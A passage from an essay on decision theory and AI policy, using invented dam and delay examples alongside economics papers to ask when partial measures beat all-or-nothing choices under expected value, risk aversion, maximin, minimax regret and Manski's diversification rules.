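Carlsmith's estimate shows how moderate-sounding probabilities can combine into one that is not moderate. He multiplied six conditional probabilities, 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, to get about 5%. Few of them would seem surprising alone. If all six had been 80%, the product would have been 26%, and at 90% it would have been 53%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people hedge a little at every step and the hedges compound. Multiplying also leaves out any route to disaster that skips a step. Ryan Greenblatt, who defended Shlegeris in the thread, agreed that Carlsmith's report has this problem and said he had thought so at the time.

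None of that shows that sounding moderate caused the errors. Two reports are a small sample, and Yudkowsky picked them. Shlegeris replied that his argument hardly applies to 2020, when people weren't yet pressing AI companies for specific safety practices. Radicals are also subject to selection, because their audiences reward alarm, and Yudkowsky's own record is mixed. As another commenter pointed out, he expected AI to go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Instead, AI systems did more and more intellectual work over several years while humanity stayed in charge. Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra on the date and further off on the speed, and nobody could have predicted either result from which of them sounded more moderate.

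## When expected value favours a partial measure

Sealing half the cracks in the old dam was the best choice under one assumption about the water and the worst under another, though the council's 20% belief was the same in both cases. A second invented example, in which the size of the measure can vary more, shows why.

In a simple example, a catastrophe has a value of −1,000 and a 20% chance of happening if people go ahead with the technology at once. Going ahead at once therefore has an expected value of 0.2 × (−1,000) = −200. People can instead delay to do safety work, and each year of delay has a value of −10. The right length of delay depends on how the risk falls as the work goes on.

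### When every year does as much as the last

In the simplest case, each year of work removes 2 percentage points of risk, so ten years remove the full 20 points. Cutting the chance of losing 1,000 by two points is worth 20, and a year costs 10, so each year has a net benefit of 10. If the first year is worth doing, so is the tenth. Ten years give a total of −100, five give −150 and none gives −200. If a year cost 25 instead, each one would lose 5 and the best number would be zero. When every year has the same net value, a partial measure is never the worst choice, but it can't beat both doing nothing and doing all ten years.

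Safety research would work like this only if the danger consisted of many similar faults that people fixed at a steady pace. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumed a steady decline of this kind, with an initial AI risk of 50% that falls by about one percentage point a year, so that solving the problem takes about fifty years. In the example, removing one point of risk is worth 10 and a year of delay loses 10, so every length of delay from zero to fifty years has the same expected value. If a year of delay lost 9, fifty years would be best, and if it lost 11, no delay would be best. Two people who disagree only about whether a year loses 9 or 11 should therefore want opposite policies.

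Rising costs can make a partial measure best even when each year of delay brings the same benefit. Suppose each year still removes 2 points, but the yearly cost of delay starts at 3 and rises by 3 each year. The sixth year costs 18 and gains 20, while the seventh costs 21 for the same gain. Expected value is therefore highest when the delay ends after six years, with a total of −143.

### When returns diminish

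Safety researchers may instead solve the easiest problems first. Suppose each year removes the same share of whatever risk remains, so that after s years the risk is

p0·e^(−ks),

where p0 is the starting risk and k measures how fast the work pays off. With k = 1, each year removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If V is the cost of the catastrophe and c the cost of a year, the expected total cost is

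p0·V·e^(−ks) + c·s.

More years shrink the first term and increase the second. The first term falls at a rate of p0·k·V·e^(−ks) per year, and it's worth carrying on until that rate has dropped to c. Solving for s gives the best length:

s* = ln(p0·k·V/c)/k.

In the example, this is ln(0.2 × 1 × 1,000/10) = ln 20, or about 3 years, which leaves a risk of about 1% and a total of −40. The first year reduces the risk from 20% to 7.4%, which is worth 126. A fourth year would reduce it from 1.0% to 0.4%, which is worth about 6, less than its cost of 10.

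On this curve, a middle belief leads to a middle action. Someone who puts the starting risk at 2% should want 0.7 years of work, and someone who puts it at 90% should want 4.5. The two averages of those estimates, 30% and 46%, give 3.4 and 3.8 years. The risk that remains at the best stopping point is c/(k·V), which doesn't depend on the starting risk. So the optimist and the pessimist should both stop when the risk falls to about 1%, and they disagree only about how long that takes.

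Disagreement about k has a less simple effect, because the best length first rises and then falls to zero as research becomes less effective. If each year removes only about 10% of the remaining risk (k = 0.1), the best length rises to 6.9 years, because the work is slow but still worth doing. If k falls below 0.05, even the first year is worth less than 10, so the best length is zero.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the same kind of curve to spending rather than delay. He assumes a 1% chance that AI causes extinction over about a decade, and that spending lowers this risk exponentially toward a floor of 0.5%. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the risk above that floor. With an average American life valued at $10 million and no value placed on future generations, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years,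 which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 12.5% if a year's GDP removes 80% of the risk above the floor, and to 7.2% if it removes 20%. If the starting risk is only 0.1%, the best spending is zero.

Diminishing returns also limit how much it is worth spending on prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result on computer security to AI agents. Under broad assumptions about how spending makes a breach less likely, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The example is within this limit, since three years cost 30, or 15% of the expected loss of 200. But the limit depends on how the benefit grows with spending, and it fails when the benefit comes all at once.

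### When nothing happens until the end

Suppose the first four years of safety work do nothing and the fifth removes all the risk. This would be roughly true if safety depended on a proof that is useless until complete, or on a treaty that does nothing until every country able to build the technology has signed. Someone who chose three years, the answer for the last curve, would lose 30 and still face the full 20% risk, for a total of −230.

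The table gives the total for no work, half the work (two and a half years) and all of it (five years).

| Years of work | Straight line, 10 a year | Diminishing returns, 10 a year | Threshold at year five, 10 a year | Threshold at year five, 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −200 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| 2.5 | −175 | −41 | −225 | −325 |
| 5 | −150 | −51 | −50 | −250 |

With a threshold, the half-measure is the worst choice at both prices. Raising the price from 10 to 50 a year changes the best choice from doing all the work to doing none, and two and a half years of work is not the best choice at any price in between. At 25 a year, doing all the work costs 125, more than 60% of the expected loss, and is still the best choice.

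### When nobody knows where the threshold is

People rarely know that the threshold lies at year five. Suppose they have only a range of possible thresholds, and must fix the length in advance because they won't be able to tell when they have done enough. (If they could tell, they could stop early, which would make starting more attractive.) After s years, the remaining risk is 20% multiplied by the chance that the threshold lies beyond s, so the shape of the payoff depends on their beliefs about the threshold.

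If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and ten years, each year has a one-in-ten chance of containing it. Each year then removes an expected 2 points of risk, so expected risk again falls in a straight line and the best choice is all or nothing. If the threshold is less likely to lie in each successive year, returns diminish and a partial measure can be best. If its probability follows a bell curve centred on five years, the early years remove almost no expected risk, but it is worth continuing past year five in case the threshold lies later.

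In all four rows below, the threshold is five years on average. The bell curve has a standard deviation of one year, and the spread that thins out is exponential.

| Belief about the threshold | Best length at 10 a year | Best length at 25 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five years | 5 years (−50) | 5 years (−125) |
| Bell curve around five | 7.0 years (−75) | 6.5 years (−176) |
| Anywhere from zero to ten, equally likely | 10 years (−100) | none (−200) |
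| Thins out over time | 6.9 years (−119) | 2.4 years (−184) |

On a scale that runs to ten years, five years is a middle action, and someone who knows the threshold is five years should choose it. If they instead think all the possible thresholds are equally likely, expected value no longer favours a middle action. If they think longer thresholds are progressively less likely, it favours a middle action again, though not five years. So great uncertainty doesn't justify a moderate policy unless we can also say which outcomes are more likely than others.

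Averaging the best choices for each possible threshold doesn't work either. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at two years or at ten. Someone who knew the threshold would choose exactly that many years, so the average of the best choices is six. But six years cost 60 and work only if the threshold is at two, for an expected total of −160, compared with −120 for two years and −100 for ten. Jones drew the model's assumptions at random ten million times and worked out the best spending for each draw. The average was 8.1% of GDP, and in about a third of the draws the best spending was zero. Each of these amounts is the best choice for a government that knows the assumptions, so 8.1% isn't necessarily the best choice for one that doesn't.

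In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a default for problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a conjecture or building a machine superintelligence, when nobody can estimate the work required even to the nearest factor of ten. He suggests treating each doubling of effort as equally likely to bring success. If the threshold lies between six months and fifty years, going from one year to two is as likely to reach it as going from ten to twenty. With a loss of 10 for each year, the best length is then about 4.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 11%. The total is −150, which is better than doing nothing but far worse than on the earlier diminishing curve.

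Cotton-Barratt gives conditions under which this default fails. If some of the work is predictable and unavoidable, effort achieves nothing until that much has been done. If people know a slow method that is certain to work, the chance of success jumps when they complete it, so it may be worth doing all the work it requires. If the problem might have no solution, people should multiply the benefit of the work by the chance that a solution exists. Someone who thinks there's only an even chance that safety work could ever succeed should therefore do about 2.2 years of it instead of 4.3.

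Climate economists also face a threshold whose position is unknown. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) found that the threat of a climate tipping point makes it best to more than double efforts to cut emissions throughout this century. It put the cost to society of emitting a ton of carbon today at $189, five times the figure from the same model without a tipping point. The resulting policy is much stronger but still stops short of ending emissions immediately. In models of this kind, each further cut costs more than the last, which favours a partial cut.

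### Risk aversion and hedging

Many people would defend a half-measure as a hedge, even if its expected value were no higher than that of the alternatives. Economists model this kind of caution with concave utility, where each extra unit of wealth adds less well-being than the one before. A person with such a utility function will give up some expected wealth to avoid a gamble.

But risk aversion, however strong, can't justify the half-measure that stops short of a threshold. That measure leaves the chance of catastrophe at 20% and makes people 25 poorer whether or not the catastrophe happens. Risk-averse people also don't always take less of a gamble when it becomes riskier. *Risk and Choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) gives an example of a risk-averse investor who doubles a stake in an asset after its returns become riskier.

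Economists distinguish self-insurance, which reduces the size of a possible loss, from self-protection, which reduces its probability, as a burglar alarm does. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that people who become more averse to risk do more self-insurance but don't necessarily do more self-protection.

Suppose a town faces the same 20% chance of losing 1,000. It can spend 100 to halve either the chance or the damage. Both options have an expected total of −200, the same as doing nothing. Now suppose the town's utility is the logarithm of its wealth. The table shows the town's wealth after the worst outcome and, in brackets, the certain wealth it would accept in place of the gamble.

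| Choice | Town with 1,200 | Town with 1,110 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 (839) | 110 (699) |
| Halve the chance | 100 (865) | 10 (637) |
| Halve the damage | 600 (974) | 510 (881) |

Both towns do best by halving the damage. Halving the chance helps the richer town a little and harms the poorer one, even though both are cautious. The money spent on prevention is gone if the disaster happens anyway, and a town left with 10 is far worse off than one left with 110. Gollier and colleagues report that in one simple case risk aversion increases prevention only if the loss has less than a 50% chance of happening, and that the cutoff differs for other utility functions. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, adds that even with a single yes-or-no loss, the payoff need not be concave in the amount of prevention, so a moderate amount may not beat both extremes.

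Slowing AI to do safety work is mostly self-protection, because it makes human extinction less likely but not less severe. Unlike the town's loss, extinction would also leave no one to use unspent money. Risk aversion matters here mainly because it affects how much people value the gains if things go well. If extra wealth adds little to lives that are already comfortable, the benefits of AI are small beside the lives at stake. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated that a planner with concave utility would accept a single extinction risk at the arrival of transformative AI only if it were below 0.28%. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones found in an earlier model that AI-driven growth was worth a risk of extinction only if utility flattens slowly, roughly as a logarithm does, or if AI greatly lengthens lives.

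Growiec and Prettner also estimate that even on very low estimates of the danger, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. But they compare a risky future with an entirely safe one, so the figure doesn't show how much safety half the money would buy. Results like these are a reason to raise V, the cost of catastrophe in the example, and the effect on the best choice again depends on the curve. If returns diminish, making V ten times larger raises the best length from 3.0 to 5.3 years. If there is instead a threshold at year five and the price is 50 a year, the totals with the larger V are −2,000 for nothing, −2,125 for half and −250 for everything. The best choice changes from nothing to everything, and the half-measure is still the worst.

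### Which curve safety research follows

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls this the central unknown in proposals to pace AI. He assumes that each month of research removes the same share of all later danger, which gives the diminishing curve above. He takes the rate from an illustration in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which a system of outside risk assessments lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a twelve-month pause and gets 8.3% a month. That corresponds to k ≈ 1.03 a year, almost the same as the k = 1 in the invented example. The match is a coincidence and doesn't support the curve's shape, because Gan assumed the shape and the AI Futures Project offered its numbers only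 "for the sake of example".

Another set of guesses suggests that returns diminish even faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at about 75% with almost no dedicated effort and 7% with ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation. If every year cut the risk by the same proportion as a fall from 75% to 40%, ten years would leave about 0.14%. So if both sets of guesses are roughly right, and Gan is right to read the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a one-year pause, the later years must cut the risk by a much smaller proportion than the first. But these are different people's guesses about different plans, so they are weak evidence.

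The AI Futures Project expects returns to rise, at least for a while, with extra time worth more late in the transition to superintelligence than early on, because the AI systems available by then can help with safety work. Amodei's claim that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little also implies that early returns are low. By contrast, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, expects diminishing returns from extra work on existential risks and, partly for that reason, prefers early work. These views are compatible if useful work begins only once models are informative enough, and then starts with the easiest problems. In that case, a pause that is very short or comes too soon is close to worthless, and a longer one has a sensible stopping point.

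Some of the risk may also be impossible to remove, however much safety work is done. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that efforts to limit the damage from advanced AI must pass through fallible bottlenecks that people may never fully overcome. Suppose that safety work cannot remove 5 of the 20 percentage points of risk in the invented example. With diminishing returns on the other 15, the best delay falls only from 3.0 years to 2.7, but the remaining risk is 6% instead of 1%. This difference hardly affects how long to delay the technology, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether to build it at all. The paper also notes that safety measures could encourage faster development of more powerful systems, in which case a small measure could be worse than none.

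A rule can create a threshold even where the danger has none. In Gan's model, research lowers the danger smoothly, but a regulator also promises to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling. The final system's risk starts at about 57 times that ceiling, and meeting it takes at least 17 months with all of a laboratory's computing power devoted to safety. A laboratory that stops halfway still exceeds the ceiling, but it leaves the world much safer than one that never starts. Whether stopping halfway counts as failure depends on whether harm rises sharply just above the ceiling or the regulator just had to pick a number.

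## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Every calculation so far needed probabilities. The council put the dam's chance of failure at 20%, and even the models with an unknown threshold used a probability for each possible threshold. When serious people's estimates of a risk are as far apart as 2% and 90%, a government may doubt that it has grounds for any single figure. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without one, and these rules lead to different conclusions about the middle option.

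### Whether people should always settle on one probability

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. When people can win a prize by betting on red or on blue, many choose red because they know its odds. If they can instead bet on "red or yellow" or on "blue or yellow", many choose "blue or yellow", which they know wins 60 times in 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) shows that no single set of odds fits both choices. Preferring red to blue implies that red is more likely, while preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that blue is more likely, since yellow wins either way.

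People who think both choices are reasonable often represent a belief by a set of probabilities. For the urn, the set would contain every probability of blue from 0 to 2/3. The encyclopedia compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability. A set also helps separate indecision from indifference. Someone indifferent between two options will choose whichever one improves slightly, but someone who can't compare them may not.

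The urn is weaker evidence than it first looks. Some experiments have found Ellsberg's pattern less common than people had thought, and some economists attribute it to suspicion that whoever offers the bet may have rigged the unknown mix. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, adds that representing beliefs as a set of probabilities makes Ellsberg's choices permissible but doesn't explain why anyone would prefer them. Explaining the preference also requires a rule for acting on the set.

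Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that no acceptable rule exists for choosing with a range of probabilities. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Suppose someone thinks the chance of toothpaste coming next is between 10% and 80%, and that nobody could reasonably be more exact. They are offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if toothpaste comes next and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if toothpaste comes next and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both bets earns $5 for certain, so refusing both is a mistake.

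A person with one exact probability never makes the mistake of refusing both bets, because Bet A is worth taking when the probability is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking when it is above 40%. But for someone whose range is 10% to 80%, Bet A is not worth taking at the top of the range and Bet B is not worth taking at the bottom. Most rules for choosing with a set of probabilities therefore allow that person to refuse both.

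One response is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too thin to determine an exact probability, it would be strange for it to determine a price of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if toothpaste comes next. Another response is that a person who has turned down Bet A should accept Bet B. Elga answers that, for someone who cares only about money, having refused Bet A does not change what Bet B is worth.

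Even if Elga is right, his conclusion doesn't settle disputes between people, because he allows that two people with the same evidence might reasonably hold different exact probabilities. An AI optimist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and a pessimist who puts it at 90% could both meet his standard, and a government acting for both would still have no agreed figure.

### Judging options by their worst outcomes

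Suppose the council with the old dam has no idea how likely the dam is to be weak. A weak dam will fail if the council does nothing. A failure still ruins 500 houses, and a new dam still costs as much as 60 houses. In this version, the half-repair costs as much as 30 houses and turns a sudden collapse into a slow leak that ruins only 50. The last column of the table shows each choice's largest regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best choice in hindsight.

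| Choice | Dam is sound | Dam is weak | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −500 | −500 | 440 |
| Half-repair | −30 | −80 | −80 | 30 |
| New dam | −60 | −60 | −60 | 60 |

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is the rule of picking the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If w(c, s) is the value of choice c when s is the true state of the world, the rule is

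max over c of [min over s of w(c, s)].

A council that follows maximin builds the new dam. The usual objection is that it would do the same even if a new dam cost 79 and every inspection had suggested that the old one was sound. Maximin does not take into account how likely the worst outcome is or how much better the other outcomes might be.

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Review of Economic Studies, 2026), Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye proved a version of this objection. They consider a policy maker who must choose between the status quo and a new policy when even unlimited data may not show which is better. If the new policy would do no better in a situation where the status quo does worst, no strategy can guarantee more than the status quo delivers there. Keeping the status quo already guarantees that much, so a maximin policy maker can ignore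 the data and keep the status quo.

Maximin depends heavily on which outcomes people include. If the worst outcome of fast AI development is extinction and the worst outcome of a ban is lost benefits, maximin favours the ban. If some country might secretly build a dangerous system despite the ban, extinction is the worst outcome of both policies, and maximin ranks them equally.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving some weight to the best outcome as well. With an optimism weight α between 0 and 1, each choice scores

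α × (best outcome) + (1 − α) × (worst outcome).

At α = 0.5 the council scores doing nothing at −250, the half-repair at −55 and the new dam at −60, so it chooses the half-repair. It makes the same choice at any α between 0.4 and about 0.93. A more pessimistic council builds the new dam, and a more optimistic one does nothing. But if the half-repair might fail completely, the town could lose all 500 houses as well as the 30 it had spent. The half-repair then scores 30 less than doing nothing at every α, so no council following Hurwicz's rule would choose it. The standard objections to the rule are that the evidence doesn't determine α and that the rule ignores all outcomes between the best and the worst.

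Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior*, gave a rule for people who have a set of probabilities P. They work out each option's expected value under every probability in the set, and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest:

max over c of [min over p in P of E_p(w(c))].

If the council thinks the chance of a weak dam is between 2% and 38%, each option's expected value is lowest at 38%. These values are −190 for doing nothing, −49 for the half-repair and −60 for the new dam, so the half-repair is best. If the range runs up to 90%, the lowest values are −450, −75 and −60, and the new dam is best. The half-repair is best whenever the top of the range is between about 7% and 60%. The bottom of the range doesn't affect the choice, so one engineer's high estimate can determine it.

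This rule also leads to the loss that Elga described. At 80%, Bet A has an expected value of −$5, and at 10%, Bet B has an expected value of −$7.50, so a person who judges each bet separately refuses both and misses the $5 that the two together gain under every probability. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*. A person who judged the two bets together would accept them.

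Worst-case reasoning over a set of probabilities can also favour splitting money. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarizes a result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal about investors who guard against every probability distribution within some distance of their best guess. As that distance grows, the best portfolio approaches an equal share in each available investment. Keeping the money is one of the options, so it gets only one share. The result assumes that the investor is about equally unsure of every option, and it seems to depend on a dislike of variance. It also concerns money, which people can divide without one investment affecting another.

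### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing each outcome with the best that anyone could have done in the same situation. Minimax regret is the rule of picking the action whose largest regret is smallest:

min over c of [max over s of (max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s))].

Here d stands for any available choice, so the inner term is the value of the best choice in state s. Under this rule, the council chooses the half-repair because, although it is never the best choice in hindsight, its largest regret is 30, compared with 60 for the new dam and 440 for doing nothing.

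*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin. The two rules agree when the best achievable result is the same in every state, but they usually differ. Climate economists have used both, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

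The standard objection comes from the statistician Herman Chernoff, whose *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954) showed that an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose an insurer offers the town a policy that would leave it 200 worse off if the dam is sound but only 10 worse off if it is weak. The best result with a weak dam is now −10 instead of −60. The half-repair's largest regret rises to 70, while the new dam's stays at 60 and the insurance policy's is 200. The council now builds the new dam, although it rejected the insurance and learned nothing about the existing dam. This switch is uncomfortably similar to that of the member who chose the half-repair as a midpoint and had to move when a third engineer proposed evacuation.

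Minimax regret may also leave the choice open. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that when the data leave a wide enough range of possible effects, infinitely many strategies minimize the largest possible regret. Two of these strategies can recommend different policies from the same data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) also points out that the rule's guarantee for policies based on data covers the average loss over all the samples researchers might have drawn, not the recommendation from the one sample they did draw, which is what matters to a government that will decide only once.

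The rule also does not always favour a middle option. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) gives conditions under which a government with noisy estimates can minimize its largest regret only by doing nothing. In the paper's two simple models, though, a cautious policy that responds only partly to the estimates is more appealing in practice, because its largest regret is often close to the smallest possible and it does much better than doing nothing in most situations. So there can be good reason to choose a partial response even if its guarantee is slightly worse.

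### Rules that remove only the clearly worse options

Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, meaning one for which some alternative is never worse and is better in at least one possible state. This principle rules out few options, and none of the three in the council's table. Doing nothing is best if the dam is sound, the new dam is best if it's weak, and the half-repair beats each of them in one of the two states.

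Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended using sets of probabilities, used a stricter test. In its basic form, it permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. Doing nothing is best for the council if the chance of a weak dam is below about 7%, the half-repair is best from there to 60%, and the new dam is best above 60%. Levi's test therefore rules out the new dam if the range is 2% to 38%, but permits all three options if the range is 2% to 90%.

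The test sometimes removes the middle option instead. Suppose a half-repair costs 50, and 250 houses would still be lost if the dam is weak. It isn't dominated, since it beats a new dam if the old one is sound and beats doing nothing if the old one is weak. But it's better than a new dam only if the chance of a weak dam is below 4%, and better than doing nothing only if that chance is above 20%, so it isn't the best choice at any probability.

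These rules may give hardly any guidance. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved that in their setting no strategy is dominated, not even ignoring the data and tossing a coin. Some people who want to do good impartially worry that uncertainty about the distant effects of their actions leaves them with no justification for preferring any action to another. In 2026, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum shared Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* on the forum as a reason to set that worry aside.

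Lempert, Popper and Bankes, the RAND researchers who defined deep uncertainty, also developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. Analysts start with a few candidate policies and use a computer model to test each one under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a policy does badly, revise it to deal with them, and test it again. Decision makers then compare the remaining weaknesses. They don't have to agree on how likely each future is, though they may have to judge whether the futures in which a policy fails are likely enough to worry about.

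*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* applies this approach to keeping the world economy growing without ruining the environment. Fixed policies, from carrying on as before to a crash program, each did badly in some plausible futures. A policy that set environmental targets and relaxed them if the costs ran too high did better across the range. It is a middle policy of a sort, because its strictness varies with what people learn. But analysts can test a policy only against the futures someone has put into the model, and people who disagree about AI also disagree about which futures belong there.

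### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) extend minimax regret to deal with such omissions. They give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it, and the weights need not add up to 1. They add a catch-all state for whatever nobody has thought of. The decision maker can't say what each option would be worth in that state, but may be able to put an upper bound on how much worse one option could be than another. The decision maker then multiplies each regret by the weight of its state and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

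Suppose the council has narrowed its choice to the half-repair and the new dam. Between these two, the half-repair's largest regret is 20 and the new dam's is 30. The council gives full weight to the two known states and a weight of 0.1 to something unforeseen, in which the half-repair might be up to 400 worse than the new dam. The half-repair's largest weighted regret is then 40, so the council builds the new dam. If the limit were 250, the weighted regret would be 25 and the council would choose the half-repair.

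Dominitz and Manski connect this to the idea that regulators should prefer options less exposed to unpleasant surprises. They suggest that in climate policy, aggressive emissions cuts might be the safe option and gradual cuts the more exposed one. So allowing for the unforeseen can move people away from the middle as well as towards it. The method needs a weight for a state that nobody can describe, which they admit people may find difficult to supply. With AI, people also disagree about which policy is most exposed to surprises.

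### When splitting the population is the best choice

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) gives a clear example of how a middle option can be right when nobody knows the probabilities. It imagines a disease, x-pox, that infects everyone in a community and kills anyone who isn't treated. There are two treatments, only one of which works. Nobody knows which one, taking both is fatal, and there is no time for an experiment.

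The health agency can give everyone the same treatment, in which case everybody lives or everybody dies. It can also give each treatment to half the community, so that half the people survive for certain. Splitting lets the community hedge, which no individual patient can do because each takes only one treatment. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. The case for splitting is stronger if the disease comes in two waves, because the first wave then shows which treatment works and everyone who falls ill later can have it.

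Manski then considers an established treatment A, whose value W(A) the agency knows from experience, and a new treatment B, whose value it knows only to be between a worst case L(B) and a best case U(B). Suppose a share of the population gets B. If B turns out as well as possible, the regret is U(B) − W(A) for everyone who got A. If it turns out as badly as possible, the regret is W(A) − L(B) for everyone who got B. Raising the share reduces the first of these losses and increases the second, so the largest regret is smallest where the two are equal. That happens when the share who get B is

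(U(B) − W(A)) / (U(B) − L(B)).

Whenever B might be better or worse than A, this share is above 0% and below 100%. Expected value instead favours giving everyone the same treatment, because the average result changes in a straight line as the share changes. It did the same when each year of delay had the same effect as the last. Maximin favours keeping everyone on A, because B's worst case is worse. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, explains that giving everyone the same treatment is the best policy in some situations and the worst in others, while a split is never the best but never does very badly.

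His schooling example shows how the share changes with evidence. Under a district's usual middle-school curriculum, students go on to complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years. The district is considering a summer preparatory program, after which the average could be anywhere from 0 to 4 grades. The rule assigns (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 0.325 of the students to the program. A year later, 90% of those students have completed their first grade, so the program's average must be between 0.9 and 3.9 grades. The district recalculates the share each year for the next group of students.

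| Years of evidence | Possible average with the program | Share assigned to the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 grades | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 |

The middle policy lasts only while the district doesn't know which option is better. After four years it knows that the program is better, and every student gets it. No group of students has to sacrifice anything for later ones, because the share assigned to the program each year is the best one under the rule, given the evidence available. Some people object that similar students should get the same treatment. Manski replies that they all have the same chance of getting the program, and that democracies already accept random calls for jury duty and have held draft lotteries.

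The share can be far from one half. Suppose the established option is worth 0 and the new one might be worth up to 100. The table varies how bad the new option could be.

| Worst case for the new option | Share who get it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 50% | 50 |
| −1,000 | about 9% | about 91 |
| −100,000 | about 0.1% | about 99.9 |

Keeping everyone on the established option has a largest regret of 100, since the new option might have been worth that much. In the first case, an even split halves that regret. In the last case, the best split reduces it by only 0.1. The formula still gives the new option a share above zero, but when the possible harm is a thousand times the possible gain, the "middle" policy is almost the same as not using the new option at all.

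### When everyone shares the outcome

Splitting the population protects people only if each person's result depends on their own treatment alone. Manski himself acknowledges this limit for climate policy. Governments could set different emission rules for different households and companies, but they couldn't confine the effects of the emissions to the people who caused them, because "we inhabit one Earth." Montiel Olea and colleagues note that people who read the share as a fraction of a population assume that one group's treatment doesn't affect the others.

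Some decisions about AI meet this condition. For example, a health service could use a new diagnostic system in a third of its hospitals, so that most mistakes stayed there and every hospital learned from them. Building a system that might escape human control doesn't meet it. If one company in eleven built such a system, about 9% of companies would take the risk (the share in the second row of the table), but everybody on Earth would be exposed to it.

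The 9% could also mean a lottery with a 9% chance that the whole world goes ahead. Measured by expected value, the regret is the same as for a split. But by dividing the community, the health agency guaranteed that half of the people would live. If it had tossed a coin to choose one treatment for everyone, either everyone would have lived or everyone would have died.

Dominitz and Manski analyze a doctor's choice between monitoring a single patient and treating the patient aggressively. Aggressive treatment is worth its side effects if the chance of illness is above some threshold, but the doctor knows only a range for that chance. If treatment fully neutralizes the disease, the minimax-regret choice is to treat when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold, and otherwise to monitor. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds the same pattern in a more general setting.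 Minimax regret splits a population between treatments when it's unclear which is better, but if splitting isn't allowed, everyone gets the same treatment, chosen according to the midpoint of the possible effects.

One Earth is like one patient. Suppose again that a measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 5%, and that estimates of the risk run from 2% to 90%. The midpoint is 46%, so minimax regret favours the whole measure. If we refuse it, the risk could be as much as 85 percentage points above the threshold, whereas if we adopt it, the risk could be at most 3 points below. If the estimates ran only from 2% to 7%, the midpoint would be 4.5% and the rule would favour doing nothing. Again, a middle belief leads to an extreme action. Elga would ask why the exact midpoint of such a vague range should matter so much.

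A single patient can still receive an intermediate dose. Manski applied minimax regret to drugs whose effectiveness and toxicity both rise with the dose, and found that a doctor should sometimes choose a dose no trial has tested. How much to slow AI is a question of this kind.

Even then, the best dose may be nearer one end of the scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares schedules for cutting global emissions and looks for the one that minimizes the largest regret across rival models. Allowing for model uncertainty favours faster cuts.

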